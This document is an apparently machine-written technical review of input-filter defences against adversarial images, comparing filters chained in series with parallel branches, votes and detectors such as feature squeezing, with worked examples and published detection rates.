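# Combining input filters in series or in parallel as a defence against adversarial images

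## Adversarial images, input filters and the two ways to combine them

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. People usually cannot see the change. For example, a stop sign may look normal to a person, but a car's sign-recognition network labels it as something else. Input filtering is an early defence that takes little computation. Before classifying a picture, the operator rounds its colours, blurs it, compresses it or adds noise to it, hoping to remove the attacker's change while keeping the object recognisable. Many defences combine several filters, either one after another or side by side on separate copies of the picture.

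### How an attacker finds an adversarial image

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, define the attacker's task as a search. Let g(x) be the label that the classifier gives to an image x. The attacker wants a second image x′ with

g(x′) ≠ g(x) and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where Δ is some measure of the distance between the two images and ε is the most that the attacker may change. An attacker with a particular wrong label t in mind needs g(x′) = t instead. The distance limit stands in for human eyesight, which is hard to write down as a formula. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, put the human into the definition as a second classifier whose answer has to stay the same, but experimenters mostly check only the distance.

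The search borrows its main tool from training. A network learns by reducing a loss J, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label y, and the gradient of J shows how to adjust each weight. An attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. For every colour value in the picture, its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in that direction:

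x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips the result so that the total change stays within ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the usual test, adds a random starting point. Attacks by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner take far longer, because they try to produce a wrong label and minimise the change at the same time. Speed rarely limits attackers, though. When Xu and colleagues ran the basic iterative method against a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it succeeded on all 100 test images at about 0.2 seconds each, with changes of about one brightness step in 255.

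### Measuring the distortion

Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The usual limit on it for small colour photographs is 8/255, or about 0.031. Every red, green and blue value can then change by up to 8 steps, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. For an image x and a limit ε, *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) defines the allowed changes δ as those for which ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and x + δ stays between 0 and 1. The second condition only keeps the result a valid picture.

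The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, measures the overall size of the change. A common limit is 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a test set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Changing all 3,072 values in a photograph by 8/255 would give an L2 distortion of 1.74, so an attacker under the L2 limit has to make smaller changes or concentrate them on the pixels that most affect the classifier's output. The L0 norm is the number of altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changes.

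The choice of norm affects how many pixels an attack changes and by how much. On CIFAR-10, the iterative L-infinity attack run by Xu and colleagues altered 99% of the pixels, by about 2 steps at most. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack altered about 2% of them, with a largest change of roughly 166 steps. A filter that works well against one of these patterns may do little against the other.

### What the common filters remove

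Xu and colleagues reduce colour depth by rounding. To keep i bits per colour channel, they multiply each value by 2ⁱ − 1, round to the nearest whole number, and divide by 2ⁱ − 1. Four bits leave 16 permitted values, 17 steps apart on the 0–255 scale. If an attacker raises a permitted value of 34 by 8 steps, the result, 42, rounds back to 34. But if the original value is 42, raising it by one step to 43 changes the rounded value from 34 to 51. If values are spread evenly across the scale, rounding erases a 2-step change in 15 cases out of 17 but an 8-step change in only 9, and it enlarges the change in the remaining cases.

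Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of the values in a small window around it. If an attacker turns one pixel in a 3 × 3 window white, the median hardly changes because it still depends mostly on the other eight values. If the attacker raises all nine values by 8 steps, the median also rises by 8. Median smoothing is therefore better suited to large changes to a few pixels than to small changes to many, which rounding handles better.

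Xu and colleagues found this pattern most clearly on MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits. Rounding pixels to black or white restored the right label on every image from Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack and on none from their L0 attack. A 3 × 3 median filter did so for under half of the first group and around 60% of the second. The pattern was much less clear on CIFAR-10, so although the rule explains why filters differ, it is not a safe way to choose one. On that dataset, a 2 × 2 median filter beat 4-bit rounding on ten of eleven attacks, including most of those that spread small changes across the whole image. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures more, from 94.8% to 89.3%, compared with 93.1% for rounding.

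Non-local means searches well beyond a pixel's immediate neighbourhood for patches that resemble the one around it, then replaces that patch with their average. Averaging cancels out noise that varies randomly from patch to patch and keeps the structure the patches share.

The bilateral filter also averages, but only over nearby pixels of similar colour. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, give the new value at pixel p as

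I′(p) = (1/W) Σ I(q) · G₁(‖p − q‖) · G₂(|I(p) − I(q)|),

where the sum runs over neighbouring pixels q, G₁ shrinks with distance, G₂ shrinks with the difference in colour, and W makes the weights add up to one. A pixel just across the edge of an object is close by but differs in colour, so it counts for little. Faint texture disappears and outlines remain.

JPEG compression converts blocks of the picture into frequency components and rounds them, discarding fine detail. *MOAT* (2026), a defence against attacks that slow a vision model down, applies random resizing and a median filter, then uses JPEG to remove the remaining fine detail. The rounding also blocks the attacker's gradient. JPEG alone can be weak at repairing adversarial images. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which compression at quality 10 out of 100 undid at most 30% of successful FGSM images made with a 16-step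 limit.

Unlike all of these, Gaussian noise removes nothing from the picture. It adds a new random amount to every colour value each time it is applied. The attacker has to choose one exact change beforehand, without knowing how the noise will then alter the picture. Ye and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.1, which is about 25 steps, or three times the largest change the attacker is allowed to make. A network has to be trained to recognise pictures that noisy.

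Every filter can also damage harmless images. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021) smoothed adversarial images by increasing amounts. Accuracy rose at first, then fell once the smoothing began to affect features that the network needed. In *VisualJevBench* (2026), a test of vision models that make structured decisions, median filtering stopped more attacks than five other defences, but no filter stopped more than 28% of attacks on average. The median filter also turned 13.89% of the correct decisions in one task into wrong ones.

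### Chains and branches

When filters are combined in series, each works on the output of the last, and the classifier runs once, at the end. With two filters, the output is g(f₂(f₁(x))). Stalder and colleagues add noise and then apply a bilateral filter up to 100 times. The order of the filters can matter because smoothing removes some of the noise added before it, but noise added afterwards reaches the classifier at full strength. Rounding and median smoothing give the same picture in either order, because rounding never reverses the ranking of two values.

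Filters in parallel form branches. Each filter processes its own copy of the picture, the classifier labels every copy, and a rule combines the outputs into one decision. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) examined a system with 72 transformations, each with its own model, and considered rules that included a majority vote, the average of the predicted probabilities, and the average of the raw scores behind them. These rules can lead to different decisions. For example, if three branches give "cat" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, with "dog" taking the rest, the result is cat by majority vote but dog by average probability. Branches also take more computation, since the classifier runs once per branch.

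A third rule compares the branches, one of which is usually the unfiltered image, and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Feature squeezing is the best-known example. The filter is used here to detect an attack rather than to repair the image, as it would in a plain chain. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) notes that the same squeezing operations can do either job. Detection is enough when the system can safely refuse the input, as in Xu and colleagues' example of a drone that flies home. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects that detection is less useful to a car that still has to read a road sign.

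Many designs mix the two arrangements. Some run several chains in parallel, while one entry described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) put a single median filter in front of several networks and averaged their predictions. Placement alone may also matter. In preliminary experiments, *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) found that a classifier of rotated pictures improved an ensemble when added as an extra member. Applying the same rotation first, so that everything else depended on its result, looked less promising, and the paper suggested that this was because its errors carried through.

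### Attackers and measures of success

An attacker's access to the model is different from their knowledge of the defence. On access, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the system in full, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about its internals and may only be able to send it images and see its outputs. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient from those outputs, or build an adversarial image on a substitute network and rely on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one model to fool another.

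A static attacker ignores the filters and attacks the bare classifier, while an adaptive attacker designs the image against the filters and classifier together. NIST treats adaptive attacks as a kind of white-box attack, but many published "white-box" tests are static. In the main experiments of Xu and colleagues, the attacker has full access to the network but does not know that filters precede it. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), an influential early study of five filters, explicitly assumes that the attacker does not know which filter is in use.

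Accuracy can be much lower when the attacker designs an image with the filter in mind. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested filters on shopping pages that AI agents read as images. Against an attacker who did not know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with Gaussian noise. Against an attacker who designed the image to account for the filter, it was 8.3% and 12.1%. The samples were small, but even the upper end of the interval around 8.3% (1.7% to 16.7%) is far below 40.0%.

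Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that a system labels correctly; *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) and some other papers call it standard accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack, and the number means little without the attack and its distortion limit. An ordinary network that Stalder and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 74.5% and a robust accuracy of 0.2% against an L-infinity attack at about 8/255. For detectors, errors on harmless images are measured by the false positive rate, the share of those images that they flag. Xu and colleagues set their threshold so that no more than 5% of harmless training images exceed it. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless images a day would see up to 50,000 false alarms daily.

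A combination of filters therefore has to protect better than its best single member, at the same distortion limit and a similar clean accuracy, against an attacker who knows it is there. Outperforming an undefended network is much easier, and so is stopping a static attacker.

### Where filter defences stand

Defences against adversarial images are usually compared with adversarial training, which changes the classifier rather than the input. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the network, adds the resulting images to the training data with their correct labels, and adjusts the weights until the network classifies more of them correctly. This takes around nine times the arithmetic of ordinary training, by the estimate that Stalder and colleagues cite, and it protects less well against kinds of attack that the training did not include. The protection is also partial. In experiments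 by Ye and colleagues, one adversarially trained network scored 82.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 47.0% on images attacked at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

NIST lists three classes of defence that have held up: adversarial training, formal verification and randomised smoothing. Ordinary input filters are not on the list, but randomised smoothing is similar to them. It classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most frequent label, so it is in effect a parallel arrangement with noise in every branch. Unlike ordinary filters, it has a mathematical guarantee for L2 changes up to a certain size.

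Other recent reviews also have reservations about input filters. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat pre-processing as a separate family of defences for image classification and add that no single mechanism covers every attack. In *E-SMAD*, Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2026) call pre-processing defences particularly vulnerable to adaptive attackers because they leave the classifier's own weaknesses in place. According to *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers typically use filters alongside other defences.

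*Dithering Defense* (2026) gives a practical reason why filters remain appealing. Many applications now use large pretrained vision models with frozen weights. Adversarial training does not suit these applications, but anyone can put a filter in front of the model. Researchers were still proposing new combinations in 2026, including the noise and bilateral filtering of Stalder and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues. Ye and colleagues warn that a lower attack success rate may only mean that the defence has disrupted the attacker's gradient.

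## What an attacker must achieve against each arrangement

An attack on a filter defence can fail because no change within the distortion limit gives the wrong result, or because such a change exists but the attacker's search missed it. The conditions for evasion concern only whether such a change exists. They differ between chains and branches, even when the filters and the classifier are the same.

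### A chain only has to fail at the end

Let f now be the classifier and g₁ to gₙ the filters, the reverse of the letters used above for a two-filter chain. The whole system is one function,

F(x) = f(gₙ(…g₂(g₁(x))…)),

and the attacker needs a change δ such that

F(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label. This is the condition for a bare classifier with F in place of f. The attacker does not have to fool the classifier on the unfiltered picture or at any stage in between. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, therefore advise anyone testing a defence to attack all of it at once and to include the pre-processing wherever possible.

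Xu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an attacker sets every pixel of a picture to either 0.49 or 0.51, so that it looks uniformly grey to a person. Rounding to one bit turns the 0.49s black and the 0.51s white, so the classifier receives whatever black-and-white image the attacker chose. This attack depends on the filter, so classifying the unfiltered copy as well would expose it, because the two outputs would differ sharply.

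Most filters turn many different pictures into the same output, and an attacker can use this to work backwards. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, first look for a filtered image z that the classifier gets wrong. They then look for the cheapest picture that the filter g turns into z:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² subject to g(x′) = z.

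If the filter crops the picture, the solution leaves the discarded border unchanged. If the filter resizes the picture, it multiplies the picture by a matrix M, and the solution has the closed form x′ = x + M⁺(z − Mx), where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M.

### Which changes get through a chain

For smooth filters and small changes, calculus gives an approximate answer. A filter's Jacobian J is a table of slopes, which list how much each output pixel moves when each input pixel moves. After the whole chain, the classifier receives approximately

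gₙ(…g₁(x)…) + Jₙ ⋯ J₂J₁δ.

When filters are in series, each filter's Jacobian multiplies the attacker's change in turn. If the first filter's Jacobian, J₁, reduces a pattern of change to zero, no later filter can restore it. Two filters that each halve a pattern without altering its shape leave a quarter of it.

A simple blur replaces each pixel in a long row with the average of itself and its two neighbours. If the attacker adds the repeating pattern +a, 0, −a, every group of three sums to zero and the blur erases the change. An alternating pattern of +a and −a shrinks to a third of its size after one pass and a ninth after two. But if the attacker raises every pixel by a, the change passes through at full strength however many times the operator repeats the blur. Another filter helps only if it shrinks patterns that the earlier ones let through and that affect the classifier's decision.

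The approximation fails for rounding. A rounding function's slope is zero almost everywhere, so the formula predicts that no change gets through, but even a one-step change does if it moves a pixel across a cutoff. Attackers can estimate the gradient using a smooth substitute for the rounding function (BPDA), though a chain can make this less accurate. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, point out that one poor approximation can ruin the gradient for the entire chain. A poor gradient makes a successful change harder to find, but does not remove it.

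### Repeating and reordering filters

Rounding an image a second time to the same number of levels changes nothing, because the first pass has already moved every value to a permitted level. The operation is idempotent (g(g(x)) = g(x)), so the second filter does not make the attacker's task harder. Nor does 8-bit rounding after 4-bit rounding, because the 8-bit filter permits all 16 values that the 4-bit filter leaves.

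Applying a median filter a second time can change the image again, but it does not always help. For example, a long row of pixels might alternate between 0.2 and 0.8. Away from the ends of the row, a three-pixel median replaces every 0.2 with 0.8 and every 0.8 with 0.2, because both neighbours of each pixel have the other value. A second pass then restores the original values.

The order of the filters makes no difference for rounding and median smoothing, but it does for rounding and averaging. Suppose three neighbouring pixels are all at 0.4, a filter replaces the centre pixel with the average of the three, and the classifier changes its label if the filtered centre pixel exceeds 0.5. The attacker must add a total of just over 0.3, and does so with the least L2 distortion by raising each pixel by about 0.1, which gives √(3 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.173. Rounding the average to 0 or 1 afterwards does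 not change this, because the rounding cutoff is also 0.5.

If the chain rounds first and averages second, the attacker can raise two of the pixels just above 0.5. They both round to 1, the third rounds to 0, and the average is 0.67. The total change needed is √(2 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.141, about 18% smaller than against the average alone, because rounding enlarges two small changes into two large ones. A chain can therefore be weaker than its strongest filter.

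### When every branch must agree

In parallel, branch i outputs hᵢ(x) = f(gᵢ(x)), where gᵢ may leave the picture unchanged. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) gives formal conditions for several ways of combining models. Its definitions cover any deterministic models, including one classifier behind several filters.

Under unanimity, the system outputs a label only if all branches give it and otherwise rejects the picture. The attacker needs

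h₁(x + δ) = h₂(x + δ) = … = hₙ(x + δ) ≠ y.

When parallel branches must agree, an attacker who wants a wrong label accepted has to produce the same wrong label in every branch. If a picture of a cat becomes "dog" in one branch and "fox" in another, the system rejects it. But requiring agreement makes the task easier for an attacker who only wants a rejection. Someone who wants a car to ignore a stop sign may only need to make one branch disagree, and can target whichever is easiest to fool.

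### When a detector compares the branches

Feature squeezing uses a different condition. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) gives the general form for a system with a detector: the model has to misclassify the image, and the detector has to accept it as harmless. In the detector built by Xu and colleagues, p(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the labels, and the attacker needs

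f(x + δ) ≠ y and maxᵢ ‖p(x + δ) − p(gᵢ(x + δ))‖₁ ≤ τ.

The L1 norm adds up the absolute differences in probability over all labels. It ranges from 0, when the two lists are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of a different label each time. The operator chooses the threshold τ.

How hard this is depends heavily on the threshold τ. Xu and colleagues used 1.1402 for their best CIFAR-10 detector. If the classifier is certain of the wrong label on the unfiltered picture, it can still give the correct label 57% and the wrong one 43% on a filtered copy without the picture being flagged, because the score is 0.57 + 0.57 = 1.14, just below the threshold. So the attacker has to move the filtered outputs towards the wrong label but may not have to fool those branches. On MNIST the threshold was 0.0029, which in the same two-label case allows each label's probability to differ by only about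 0.15 percentage points, so the branches have to give almost identical outputs.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked an earlier version that took the largest difference between any two of the three outputs. In that version the filtered copies also have to resemble each other. For a different system, with three separately designed detectors, they showed how to turn all the conditions into one. Each detector j produces a number Dⱼ(x) that is positive when it raises an alarm. Since one alarm is enough for rejection, the system's alarm is D(x) = maxⱼ Dⱼ(x). They then added one extra label, "adversarial", to the classifier and gave it the score

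(D(x) + 1) × (the largest ordinary score).

As long as the largest ordinary score is positive, the extra label has the highest score exactly when at least one detector flags the image. The attacker can therefore run a standard attack on this enlarged classifier, aiming for any wrong label except the extra one. With branches, too, the attacker has to satisfy a single condition on a single function, although fewer changes to the image may satisfy it.

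### Votes and averages

Under the majority rule that Jonas and Evans define, an attacker must make more than half the branches give the same wrong label, and the system rejects the picture if no label has a majority. With three branches, the attacker needs to fool only two and can choose the easiest pair, so may never have to fool the hardest branch. A system that always outputs the most frequent label can fail even when less than a majority of branches agree on a wrong label. If five branches answer "dog", "dog", "cat", "fox" and "wolf", then "dog" wins with two votes.

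When the system averages scores, the attacker needs some wrong label j whose total across the branches exceeds the correct label's total:

Σᵢ zᵢ(j) > Σᵢ zᵢ(y),

where zᵢ(j) is the score that branch i gives to label j. Jonas and Evans prove a useful relation between this rule and unanimity. If every branch ranks the same wrong label first, the average does too. Any change that defeats unanimity therefore also defeats averaging, and averaging never costs the attacker more.

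Fooling an average of the branches' scores can take less effort, because one very confident branch can outweigh the others, as in the earlier cat-and-dog example. Raw scores also depend on each model's scale. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) notes that multiplying a model's outputs by a constant leaves its robustness unchanged but multiplies its margin, the lead of one label over another. Scale matters less when all branches share one classifier than when each has its own network. Averaging probabilities instead of raw scores limits the effect, because no lead can then exceed 1.

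Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) point out in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that averaging raw scores can make a system more vulnerable than its worst branch. For example, an attacker might be able to fool one branch on only half the pictures and the other branch on only the other half. If the fooled branch is always wrong by a large enough margin, the average is wrong on every picture.

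Some systems average over chains of randomly chosen filters. In the design that Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner tested, the operator draws a new sequence of transformations from a pool of 33 for each copy of the image, then averages the classifier's probabilities over the copies. The attacker cannot know the draws in advance, so δ has to make the averaged prediction wrong for most of the sequences that could be drawn.

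### One branch picked at random

Instead of running every branch, a system can choose one at random for each picture. If it picks branch i with probability αᵢ, the attacker looks for the change that maximises the total probability of the branches it fools:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σᵢ αᵢ · 1[hᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

For two branches, Dbouk and Shanbhag work out exactly when this helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of pictures on which an attacker can fool each branch alone. Let P be the share on which the attacker can fool either branch but has no single change that fools both. Random choice beats the better branch only if P is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best policy is then to pick each branch half the time, which gives the attacker an average success rate of

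½(η₁ + η₂ − P).

With η₁ = 50%, η₂ = 60% and P = 30%, the result is 40%, lower than the better branch's 50%. With P = 5% it would be 52.5%, so the operator would do better to always use the first branch. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that a large P is hard to achieve in practice because attacks transfer between models.

They also prove limits on random choice for any number of branches. If an attacker can fool each of M branches on a share η of pictures, choosing a branch at random cannot reduce the attacker's success rate below η/M. With three branches that each fail on 60% of pictures, the rate could fall to 20% at best. Random choice also cannot do worse than the weakest branch, which averaging raw scores does not guarantee.

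These figures assume one attempt per picture. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who keeps resubmitting the same image. If the system labels it correctly with probability p each time, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. An image that fools one of three equally likely branches succeeds on a third of single attempts, but the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. The attacker does not have to improve the image between attempts, only to see the label that comes back. An attacker who needs one success and can try freely again only has to fool the easiest branch.

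### Why the joint cost is not the sum

Let cᵢ be the smallest distortion that makes branch i output a particular wrong label. A change that does this to every branch must do it to the hardest one, so

joint cost ≥ max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

Every parallel branch receives the same altered image, so the sizes of the changes needed to fool each branch do not simply add up. If one of the smallest changes that fool the hardest branch also fools the others, the attacker needs nothing larger. Otherwise the attacker needs a larger change, and one that fools every branch may not exist.

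The three pixels at 0.4 illustrate this for rounding and median smoothing, though the example is not a measurement. The classifier again changes its label when the centre pixel exceeds 0.5 after filtering. Rounding sends values above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0, and the median filter replaces the centre pixel with the middle value of the three. All the attacks below change each pixel they alter by very slightly more than 0.1.

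| System | Pixels to raise above 0.5 | Least L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Centre | 0.100 |
| Rounding | Centre | 0.100 |
| Median | Any two | 0.141 |
| Median, then rounding | Any two | 0.141 |
| All three branches must agree (unfiltered, rounded, median) | Centre and one neighbour | 0.141 |
| Majority vote of the same three branches | Centre | 0.100 |

An attacker facing only the median filter could raise the two outer pixels, but that would not fool the unfiltered and rounded branches. Raising the centre pixel and one neighbour fools all three branches with the same amount of distortion. Requiring the branches to agree therefore forces the attacker to use exactly as much distortion as the median filter would alone, although the amounts needed to fool each branch separately add up to 0.341. The majority vote is weaker than the median alone, because the unfiltered and rounded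 branches fail together and outvote it. If the attacker's limit is on L-infinity distortion instead, every system in the table can be fooled with the same amount, just over 0.1.

A detector that compares probabilities gives a different result. Suppose the classifier's probability for the wrong label equals the centre pixel's value after filtering. On the untouched picture, that probability is 0.4 without a filter and 0 after rounding, so the L1 score is already 0.8, and the operator has to set τ to at least 0.8 to avoid a false alarm. At τ = 0.8, the attacker has to raise the centre pixel to 0.6, which makes the unfiltered and rounded outputs 0.6 and 1 and keeps the score at 0.8. This change of 0.2 is larger than the one needed when the detector checks whether labels agree, but the median branch still gives the correct label.

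This helps explain why Tramèr and colleagues often found that defeating one or two components of a complicated defence was enough to defeat the whole. If the smallest change that fools the hardest branch also fools the others, the attacker can design that change without considering the other branches. How often this happens with real filters has to be measured, and He and colleagues measured the distortions for feature squeezing.

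### Branches that need different changes

Fooling all the branches at once takes a perturbation with a larger L2 norm when the branches respond to different parts of the picture. Suppose one branch fails if the attacker raises the first pixel by 0.1, and another fails if the attacker raises the second pixel by 0.1. Fooling both requires an L2 norm of √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141, which is more than the 0.1 that either branch requires alone but less than the sum of 0.2. With nine such branches, each sensitive to its own pixel, the required L2 norm would be 0.3, while the L-infinity norm would still be 0.1.

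Simple geometry covers the cases in between. Suppose two branches each cost c alone, each has a straight decision boundary, and the most efficient directions for fooling them are at an angle θ. The joint L2 cost is then

c / cos(θ/2).

The smallest change that fools both branches is c when θ is 0°, 1.41c at 90°, and 2c at 120°, which equals the sum of the changes needed to fool each branch separately. Beyond 120° it exceeds that sum, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 180°. At 180° the branches need opposite changes. For example, if one fails only when a pixel rises by 0.1 and the other only when the same pixel falls by 0.1, no image fools both. If the system requires the branches to agree, the attacker can then only cause a rejection. If it picks a branch at random with equal odds, the attacker can still succeed half the time on a single attempt.

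Real decision boundaries curve, but the same reasoning holds approximately over short distances. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) assumes that a small change v lowers a model's confidence in the correct label exactly when v · ∇h(x) < 0, where ∇h is the gradient of that confidence. One change then lowers the confidence of every branch if its dot product with every branch's gradient is negative. For two branches with non-zero gradients, such a change exists unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. For more branches, it exists unless some weighted sum of the gradients is zero, with non-negative weights that are not all zero.

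An attack may still be possible when the gradients oppose each other at one point. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes an attack that alternated between fooling a classifier and avoiding its detector, and the two steps often pointed in opposite directions. Keeping each step against the classifier at right angles to the detector's gradient stopped progress on one from undoing progress on the other. The attack reduced the detector's AUC to 0.02. The AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5, and this detector almost always ranked the two the wrong way round.

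### What extra detectors cost the defender

If a system raises an alarm whenever any branch does, each added branch brings its own false alarms. Suppose three detectors each independently flag 5% of harmless images. The chance that none flags a given harmless image is 0.95³, or about 86%, so together they flag about 14%. To bring the total back to 5%, the operator would have to tune each detector to flag only 1.7%, which makes each less sensitive to attacks. Real detectors are rarely independent. With each detector at 5%, the total could range from 5%, if all three flagged the same harmless images, to 15%, if no two flagged the same one.

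Xu and colleagues note that taking the largest score over several filters also means taking the score of whichever filter damages a harmless image most. Their thresholds show the effect. With false positives limited to 5% on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 0.3301 for 5-bit rounding alone, 0.2910 for non-local means alone and 1.1296 for median smoothing alone. The joint detector used 1.1402 for all three, so the median branch lost almost nothing, but the other two had to tolerate differences more than three times as large as they would have alone. On ImageNet, even a joint threshold of 1.2128 wrongly flagged 8.33% of the harmless images held back for testing, which was more than intended. Xu and colleagues suggest that a separate threshold for each filter might work better. The most damaging filter would then no longer set the threshold for every branch, but the operator would still have to divide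 the same allowance of false alarms among them.

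## The case for combining: filters that catch different attacks

Different filters, such as rounding and median smoothing, work best against different attacks. Operators seldom know which attack to expect, so they usually can't choose one filter to match it. Xu and colleagues give this as the main reason for running several filters at once. Simple filters are also easy to add, because they need no training and leave the classifier unchanged.

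More generally, they argue that pixels can take far more colours than a classifier needs to recognise an object, which gives an attacker room to search. With 8 bits per channel, a pixel can take about 16.8 million colours. A filter merges many slightly different pictures into one, so the attacker has fewer distinct pictures to choose from.

### How feature squeezing works

Feature squeezing runs the same classifier on the original picture and on one copy per filter, then computes an L1 score comparing each copy with the original. If the largest score exceeds the threshold, the system rejects the picture. Otherwise it outputs the classifier's label for the original, so a harsh filter can cause a false alarm but cannot make the system mislabel a harmless picture.

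Suppose the classifier gives an altered picture a 90% probability of "dog" and 10% of "cat". After rounding, the probabilities are 80% and 20%, a difference of 0.2. After median smoothing, they are 20% and 80%, a difference of 1.4. The score is the larger difference, 1.4, which is above the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402. The average would have been 0.8, which is below it. Xu and colleagues chose the maximum because they expected different filters to work against different attacks, and the one that worked to produce the largest difference.

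They set the threshold using only harmless images, which makes the detector easy to set up. This also avoids the overfitting common in detectors trained on adversarial images, which tend to fit too closely to the attacks in their training data.

The test used eleven static attacks. FGSM, the basic iterative method and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, succeed if the classifier outputs any wrong label. The other eight come from four targeted attacks: Carlini and Wagner's L2, L-infinity and L0 attacks, and JSMA, which makes large changes to the few pixels that most affect the output. Each of the four ran twice, once targeting the next label in the list and once targeting the label the classifier rated least likely.

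Each attack started from the same 100 correctly classified images per dataset. Xu and colleagues left out DeepFool on MNIST, where it produced unrecognisable digits, and JSMA on ImageNet, where it needed more memory than the test machine had. They added an equal number of harmless images and randomly split the total in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to measure detection.

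### How much the extra filters added

The detection rates below cover only adversarial images that fooled the unprotected classifier. "The best single filter" means the one with the highest detection rate over all attacks together.

| Dataset | Best single filter | Detection | Joint detector | Detection | False positives of joint detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding | 90.3% | 1-bit rounding, 2 × 2 median | 98.15% | 3.98% |
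| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 median | 83.6% | 5-bit rounding, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 2 × 2 median | 81.6% | 5-bit rounding, 2 × 2 median, non-local means | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The proponents' best evidence comes from MNIST. Rounding to black or white detected at least 97.9% of the images from every attack except the two versions of the L0 attack, where it detected about 56%. The median filter detected 82% and 94% of those L0 images but only 28% of the images from the basic iterative method. Together, the two filters detected 91% and 94% of the L0 images and still detected 97.9% of the images from the iterative method.

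On CIFAR-10, adding two filters to the median filter raised the detection rate by only about one percentage point, even against static attackers. The published rates correspond to an increase from 454 to 459 detections out of 543 successful attacks. The median filter already matched or beat every other filter on all eleven attacks, and the others mostly missed the same images it did. No single filter detected more than 18.8% of the FGSM images, and the joint detector caught only 20.8%.

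Xu and colleagues suspect that their filters do worse against FGSM and the basic iterative method than against Carlini and Wagner's attacks because the first two make larger changes, which the filters are worse at removing. This explanation fits FGSM but not the iterative method on CIFAR-10, whose changes were smaller than those of Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack in both L2 and L-infinity distortion. The joint detector still caught only 55% of the iterative method's images, compared with at least 98% of the L-infinity attack's.

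The gain on ImageNet was larger, at about four points. Detection of the basic iterative method rose from 42% with the median filter alone to 64%. But the joint detector also flagged more harmless images than intended. Without the median filter's false positive rate on the same images, it is unclear how much of the gain came from flagging more images overall.

Another problem is that Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of filters on each dataset and reported the one with the best detection over all the attacks. Although the threshold did not depend on the attacks, the choice of filters did, which weakens the claim that the detector would work against unknown attacks. Choosing filters this way could easily produce a lead of five images on CIFAR-10.

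The best combinations did not always contain the best individual filters. On ImageNet, 3-bit rounding alone detected 75.1% of attacks and 5-bit rounding only 60.6%, yet the best joint detector used 5-bit rounding. This is probably because the filters in a joint detector share one threshold. Alone, 3-bit rounding needed a threshold of 1.4417 and 5-bit rounding only 0.3528, so including 3-bit rounding would have raised the shared threshold and made the whole detector less sensitive.

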